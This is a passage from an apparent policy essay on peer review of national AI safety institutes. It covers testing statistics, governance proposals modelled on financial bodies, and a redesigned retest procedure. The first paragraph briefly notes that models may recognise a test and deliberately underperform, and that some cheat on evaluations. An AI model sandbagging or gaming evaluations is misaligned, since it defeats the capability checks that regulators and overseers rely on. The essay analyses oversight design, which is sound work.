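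The hardest declaration to review is that a model has not reached a trigger. If testers try a dangerous task 20 times and the model fails every time, they can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is below about 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 failures in a row. Even then, the model might have succeeded with better instructions or tools, or it might have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. Test results can also overstate a model's ability, and CAISI's researchers have written about models that cheat on evaluations.

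Reviewers should therefore ask for the reasoning as well as the score. They could start from the paper France's institute wrote for the network, which advises evaluators to settle before a test what decision it will inform and which results would change that decision. An institute that wrote down its threshold before testing could not quietly raise it afterwards. Reviewers could compare the original threshold with the results and ask how the institute dealt with uncertainty and with staff who disagreed.

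Outsiders cannot make this comparison in the American case. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that research centres working for the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the process, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not rely on AI developers for money. Because they depend on the government, they would be a better check on technical errors than on political pressure. Officials from a foreign institute would have less to fear from Washington, but the NSA would be very unlikely to show them its classified tests.

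## Whether an FSB-style review would discipline an AI safety institute

A peer review would discipline an AI safety institute if expecting one made the institute test more rigorously or report more honestly. Several writers have proposed financial institutions as models for governing AI, but most have focused more on countries and companies than on the institutes that do the testing.

### Who has proposed a financial model for AI

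The political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed an AI counterpart to the FSB in *The AI power paradox* (2023). It would be one of three bodies, according to a summary by One World Trust, a British think tank. A scientific panel would establish the facts about AI, as the UN's climate panel does for global warming. A second body would manage tensions between the main AI powers, especially the United States and China. The third, a Geotechnology Stability Board, would deal with risks from AI as the FSB deals with risks to finance.

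*Technoprudentialism* (2023), from Bremmer's consultancy, Eurasia Group, argues that financial bodies operate "largely above normal politics" because everyone recognises that stability is too important to neglect. GZERO Media's *Can the world learn how to govern artificial intelligence* adds that the United States, China and Europe work together in the FSB despite their conflicts.

The FSB was able to publish a poor rating even of China in October 2026, but politics still limits what its reviews achieve, since national parliaments have held up FSB recommendations for years. Governments also have a weaker common interest in AI than in finance. A banking crisis in one large economy hurts the others, whereas many officials hope to gain from being ahead in AI.

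The American think tank SCSP has proposed a forum under the G20, called FAIRR, where officials, companies and academics would work towards common rules for national regulators to apply. Like the FSB, it would rely on non-binding agreements and on enough large economies joining that others would follow.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a much stricter system. Each country would license its own developers of the most powerful models, and an International AI Organization would certify the country if it had adopted the agreed rules and could enforce them. Certification would probably also assess results, as the FATF's effectiveness ratings do. Other countries would refuse products that depend on AI from uncertified countries. The proposal borrows from aviation, where the United States can ban a country's airlines if that country's aviation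 authority falls short of international standards.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar organisation and several ways it could monitor governments. In the mildest version, governments would report on themselves. A stricter body would examine whether they had adopted the rules and sometimes whether they enforced them, as the FATF does. The most intrusive would inspect large data centres. An FSB country review falls between self-reporting and a FATF evaluation. Ho and colleagues warn that the more intrusive the monitoring is, the harder it will be for governments to agree on it.

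Proposals from 2026 draw on other parts of the financial system. Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, argues that finance is a better model than nuclear arms control because private companies are developing AI on commercial infrastructure around the world. Wagman, who once chaired the FATF's risk group, wants panels of public- and private-sector experts to review both states and companies, with increasingly serious consequences for those that fall short.

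*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta 2026) adapts the Basel capital rules to AI. Developers would need stronger safeguards for the systems they use internally as those systems became more powerful, and national bodies such as the British institute would collect reports in a common format.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, prefers a body based on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it would vet the most advanced models before release and could slow the industry down. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in July that the success of such a body would depend on design choices people were then making. A FINRA-style body would check developers, so it would not replace a review of institutes. Foreign reviewers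 might one day have to examine it too.

#### Objections to the analogy

Some critics doubt that any single institution is a good model. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) considers AI too varied and geopolitics too complicated for one global body, and expects several overlapping ones. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, found that many authors want to combine features of different institutions. It also reports concerns that AI is developing faster than institutions can respond and that governments disagree about its risks.

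The law professor Christina Parajon Skinner makes a different objection in a chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024). She calls the peer reviews of the FSB, the Basel Committee and the FATF "soft enforcement", and worries that outside interests could capture these bodies, because no legislature created them and the public cannot easily find out who sits in their working groups. Her objection applies less to FSB peer reviews, since the FSB names its reviewers in each report. But capture would be a serious risk in AI, because so many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that make them.

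The FSB could sensibly leave reviews of AI safety institutes to another body, because its members supervise banks and markets and have little experience of judging whether a model can design a weapon. It could review how financial supervisors prepare for AI-assisted attacks. The FSB already takes an interest in AI. Roland (2026), in *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*, reports that Bailey, the FSB's chair, warned the G20 in August that the risks from advanced AI "will not respect national borders". PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* reports that he has also urged regulators to make the safe release of advanced models a priority. LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, another literature review, describes a group of proposals for adapting existing bodies, including one for a G20 committee on AI.

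### Five conditions for an effective review

An FSB-style review could discipline an institute if it had an agreed standard, competent and independent reviewers, access to the important evidence, candid published findings and consequences for ignoring them. Reviews in finance meet these conditions only partly.

#### An agreed standard

FSB reviewers usually measure a country against a standard its government has already accepted, such as the *Key Attributes* for failing banks. Governments have no such standard for deciding when an AI model is dangerous. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 20 jurisdictions regulate much the same subjects in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else.

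For example, 17 of the 20 define which general-purpose models their rules cover. Only the European Union and South Korea base the definition on a property of the model itself and give a number for it. The other 15 use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Two institutes could therefore treat the same model differently, and a reviewer would have to accept that both had followed their own country's rules.

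The institutes could start by agreeing on one AI capability, such as carrying out a cyber-attack without human help. They would need to settle the tasks, the number of attempts and the success rate that counts as reaching the trigger.

Such a standard would soon be out of date. Ho and colleagues point out that international standard-setting tends to be slow. Wagman expects technical procedures to become obsolete within months, so she would judge results instead. Mehta suggests revising the common reporting format at least once a year, with an emergency procedure for new kinds of risk. Regular revision seems more practical, because judging an institute by results could mean waiting for a disaster it failed to predict.

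#### Competent and independent reviewers

The FSB can recruit reviewers from 24 countries and jurisdictions, all with established financial authorities. The network of AI safety institutes has ten members, and their expertise is very uneven. Most potential reviewers of the British institute would come from members with much less experience of testing AI systems.

Independent reviewers would also be harder to find. Almost all the leading developers are American or Chinese, and China does not belong to the network. An institute in Canada or Japan needs the goodwill of American companies to see their unreleased models, so its staff have a reason to go easy on the American centre. American reviewers might want to protect their own companies from a strict foreign institute.

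A permanent team with its own budget would help, especially if it recruited from universities and private testing firms as well as governments. Reviewers should not examine tests of a model made by a recent employer. Mehta proposes a similar rule for the groups that would respond to reported dangers. Company staff would take turns serving in these groups but stay out of cases involving their employer.

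The leading AI countries would probably want some control over the review team. Trager and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reserves board seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and suggest something similar for AI. This might persuade the United States to take part, but it would give a lot of influence to the countries whose institutes most need checking.

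#### Access to the important evidence

Most AI safety institutes, unlike financial supervisors, see only what companies agree to show them. A foreign reviewer would need permission from both the institute and the company to see the same material, and in the United States might also need a security clearance that the government would be unlikely to grant.

Companies would have good reason to hesitate. Trager and colleagues warn that some governments might use international monitoring to learn about the leading companies in rival states, as governments are believed to have done through the IAEA. They therefore propose that national regulators deal with the companies and that the international body examine only the regulators. This protects trade secrets, but it leaves reviewers dependent on the regulators they are checking, as FSB reviewers are.

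Reviewers could instead bring their own test tasks to the institute and run them on the model there. They would see the model's answers but could not copy the model. Anyone with enough computing power needs no permission to retest an institute's findings on models whose developers have published the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

Access also affects how informative a test is. Mehta proposes a measure that counts an hour of expert testing in full if the tester can examine the model's internals, but as only 0.2 hours if the tester can only send it questions. Before any adjustment for the testers' independence, 1,000 hours of testing through questions alone would equal 200 hours with full access. The weights are illustrative, but a review could use the same idea to report what kind of access an institute had and prevent it from presenting many hours of testing as proof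 of a thorough test.

#### Candid publication

The FSB is usually polite in its reports, but it was blunt when it rated public backstops. It could explain what was wrong with each country's funding without helping anyone do harm.

A report on an AI safety institute would often have to leave out details. If reviewers explained how they got a model to plan an attack that the institute had missed, criminals could copy the method. An institute could use the same argument to hide an embarrassing mistake.

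The reviewers could publish their results and keep their methods confidential. They might report publicly that they retested four declarations, agreed with three and found that the fourth understated the model's ability to attack computer networks. The institute and the developer would get the technical details. An institute should be able to request deletions only on narrow grounds, as in the FSB's rules, and somebody outside the institute should decide whether to grant them.

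#### A cost for ignoring the findings

The FSB can apply only peer pressure, whereas foreign banks often make it costly for a country to be on an FATF list. AI has no obvious equivalent to those banks.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses whether companies that rent out computing power could play a similar part, since many developers depend on them. But it notes that a developer with its own data centre does not need them.

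Trager and colleagues would instead use trade, requiring every certified country to write the trade restrictions into its own law. A government that wants to punish an offender normally has to persuade others to join in, but with the restrictions already in law, governments would have to organise to avoid imposing them. This is clever, but it's hard to imagine many countries cutting themselves off from American models because reviewers had criticised the American centre. Ho and colleagues suggest rewards for taking part, such as access to AI technology or computing resources.

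A smaller penalty might be more realistic. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) says the institutes formed their network partly to promote mutual recognition, in which countries accept one another's risk assessments. Members could stop recognising an institute's assessments until it had corrected a serious fault, and developers would then have to be tested again elsewhere. This would give developers a commercial reason to want a credible home institute, much as local banks have a reason to press their government to get their country off the grey list. The penalty would work only where a government requires tests or relies on them, as the European Union does under the AI Act.

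### What a review would miss if it retested nothing

Suppose several governments agree to halt the training of any model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. A developer tests its latest model and sends the results to its national institute. The institute runs its own tests and declares that the model lacks this ability. An international body relies on the declaration and takes no action.

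The institute makes 20 such declarations, and two of them are wrong, perhaps because its testers allowed the models too few attempts. Reviewers read the institute's procedures, which are sensible and up to date, and interview the staff, whom they find competent. Unless the reviewers retest models, they have no direct way to discover either mistake.

If they retest three randomly chosen declarations, the chance that they miss both errors is 18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18, or about 72%, so they have about a 28% chance of finding at least one. If they retest ten, they miss both errors only if both are among the ten they leave out. The chance of that is 10/20 × 9/19, or about 24%, so they have about a 76% chance of finding at least one.

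These figures are calculated as if a retest were always accurate, which is optimistic. The last column of the table shows the figures if a retest detects only half of the errors it covers.

| Declarations retested | Chance of finding an error, perfect retests | Chance of finding an error, retests that catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 28% | 15% |
| 5 | 45% | 24% |
| 10 | 76% | 44% |
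| 16 | 97% | 64% |
| 20 | 100% | 75% |

If retests are imperfect, reviewers who checked every declaration would still have a one in four chance of finding nothing. The quality of the retests therefore matters as much as their number. Reviewers who use the same tasks and settings as the institute may repeat its mistakes.

Retests can also lead to false accusations against an institute. If they wrongly reject 5% of correct declarations, ten retests have about a 37% chance of producing at least one false accusation. The institute should be able to see the evidence and respond to it before publication.

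Reviewers could improve their odds of finding an error by retesting close calls, the declarations in which the model came near the trigger. Suppose six of the 20 declarations were close calls and both errors were among them. Retesting three of those six would find at least one error 80% of the time, compared with 28% for three chosen at random from all 20. But an institute that knew reviewers looked only at close calls could avoid attention by reporting a comfortable margin. Retesting a mixture of close calls and randomly chosen declarations would be safer.

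An institute tempted to make a false declaration about a model would care most about the chance that reviewers retest that model, which is 15% if they choose three of the 20 models at random and 50% if they choose ten. A 15% risk might not deter an institute under pressure from a minister, particularly if the only consequence of being caught were a critical paragraph months later.

Reviewers should also blame the institute only for missing what it could have found with the methods available at the time. Testers keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities, so a retest six months later might succeed by using a technique that did not exist during the original test. The original declaration would still be wrong about the model, and the public should know that.

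### How fast the subject changes

The British institute reported on 1 December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten its hardest simulated company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat its small, weakly defended network only in April. In the December tests, the institute switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the change took about eight months, which is about as long as an FSB country review (six to nine months).

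| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| From the first model to beat the British institute's small network to models that beat its hardest | About 8 months |
| An FSB country review | 6–9 months |
| Age of the information in the FSB's reports on Spain and the Netherlands | About 4 months at publication |
| The country's progress note | 1–2 years after the report |
| The next country review | About 9.5 years after the last, on average |

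If reviewers had started work on the British institute in April, they might well have asked whether its small network was still a difficult enough test. A report published in December with information four months old would have described the institute as it was in August, and the institute might have replaced the tests by the time it read the recommendation. By its progress note in December 2027 or later, the finding would probably be of only historical interest.

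Mehta argues that safeguards should respond to changes in AI on a timescale of weeks to a few quarters, rather than the multi-year cycles of banking. That timescale would also suit a review of test results. But rules on conflicts of interest, the appointment of the institute's head and the right to publish could stay much the same for years, so an ordinary review every two or three years might be enough for them.

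Financial officials can also move quickly when they do not have to agree on a report. In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos, the FSB was already collecting information from its members about the model's risks, according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). It planned to share what it learned with regulators and central banks. AI safety institutes could exchange urgent findings in the same way, but that would not establish whether any of them had tested a model properly.

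### A redesigned review

To discipline an institute, a review would have to retest models soon after each declaration. The following procedure keeps the FSB's practice of having members check one another but changes most of the FSB's other rules. Deadlines count from the day of the declaration.

| Step | What happens | Deadline | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Standing team | The network employs its own testers on contracts of several years | In place beforehand | Institutes lose scarce experts and have less control over who reviews them |
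| 2. Sealed plan | Before it tests a model, the institute deposits its threshold, test budget and rule for deciding | Before testing | The institute has less freedom to adapt, and a leak would help a developer prepare for the test |
| 3. Draw | A lottery gives each declaration a 50% chance of a retest, and the team can add close calls | Day 1 | Developers face some uncertainty and delay |
| 4. Retest | The team runs its own tasks on the same version of the model, at the institute | Day 30 | A short test may miss something, and classified work stays out of reach |
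| 5. Reply | The institute sees the evidence and can correct its declaration or dispute the finding | Day 40 | The institute can correct an error before the public hears of it |
| 6. Publication | The team publishes a rating and the institute's reply, without a vote by members | Day 45 | Governments may take offence, and the team may sometimes be wrong in public |
| 7. Repair | The institute fixes the fault and the team tests again; if it fails, members stop recognising its declarations | Day 105 | Developers have to repeat tests, and a member may leave the network |

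The lottery has almost the same chance of catching an error as the ten retests in the earlier example. If two of 20 declarations are wrong and each declaration has a 50% chance of a retest, the team will retest at least one of the wrong ones 75% of the time. The lottery is also faster, because the team doesn't have to wait until the institute has made all 20.

The sealed plan would apply the French institute's advice to settle thresholds in advance, and it would help reviewers tell an honest mistake from a dishonest one. If an institute followed its plan and still got the answer wrong, the reviewers could recommend a larger test budget or better tools.

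The team should choose from a few fixed ratings, such as "confirmed", "uncertain" and "wrong". A single wrong declaration does not necessarily mean the institute is bad at its job, so the team should also publish how many of the institute's declarations it has retested and how many of those it confirmed. Readers could then see whether the errors formed a pattern.

#### Staff and cost

The workload would depend mainly on how many models the team retested. Suppose five institutes each make 20 declarations a year, and each retest takes two people three weeks. The lottery would produce about 50 retests a year, which would take 300 person-weeks, or nearly seven full-time testers working 44 weeks a year. Three retests for every 20 declarations would take 90 person-weeks, or about two testers.

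With the lottery, the redesigned review would need more labour than all the FSB's reviewers supply under its planned programme, which is at most about 218 person-weeks a year. It would also need computing power and secure rooms, but its seven testers would still be a small team compared with the British institute's technical staff. Governments could easily afford the review, but they might struggle to find seven suitable people willing to accept a public salary.

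#### Who would agree to it

Governments would probably find publication without a vote the hardest rule to accept, since FSB members can press for changes to every draft. Under the rule, an institute would have ten days to reply but could not change the rating. Without it, the other members could spend months softening a report that needs to appear within weeks.

The United States would probably refuse to be reviewed, because it runs classified tests and resists foreign rules. But a review without it would still cover tests by the British institute and the EU's AI Office, which both examine American models.

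Ho and colleagues accept that a small group of countries may have to act first on urgent risks, though they warn that others could then be harder to bring in. A few institutes could try the procedure for a year on models with published weights, which they could test without a company's permission. They would find out how often two competent teams disagree. If the teams disagreed on a third of the models, the institutes would need to improve the tests before anyone attached a penalty to the results.

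### The case for a milder review

A review without retests or penalties could still do some good. Skinner describes the realist view of financial bodies, which holds that any coordination is better than none. She also notes that informal arrangements adapt more easily than formal institutions, and that officials who already know and trust one another work together more easily in a crisis. If a dangerous model appeared, an institute would benefit from knowing whom to call in Seoul or London.

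Mild reviews may also suit institutes better than they suit financial supervisors. Many weaknesses in AI testing are probably small enough for officials to fix themselves, and peer pressure seems to work best on weaknesses of that kind. An institute that allows a model too few attempts at a task can usually allow more without a new law, and its staff may welcome the advice. Most of them presumably want to find dangerous capabilities and would be embarrassed to learn that colleagues abroad had found one they missed.

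Reviews that start mild could also become stronger. The FSB ran peer reviews for 16 years before it published formal ratings of named jurisdictions in its backstop review. If it had insisted on grades and penalties in 2010, some members might have refused to take part. Governments that have let foreign colleagues read their test plans might later let them run a test. However, the FSB's pace would be far too slow for AI.

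A mild review would do little about an institute that knew its declaration was false, or whose minister did not want to hear that a model had reached a trigger. It could even make matters worse, because an international body might rely more heavily on an institute that had passed a review, although the reviewers had only read its procedures. To reduce that risk, every report should state near the top how many of the institute's declarations the reviewers retested, even if they retested none.
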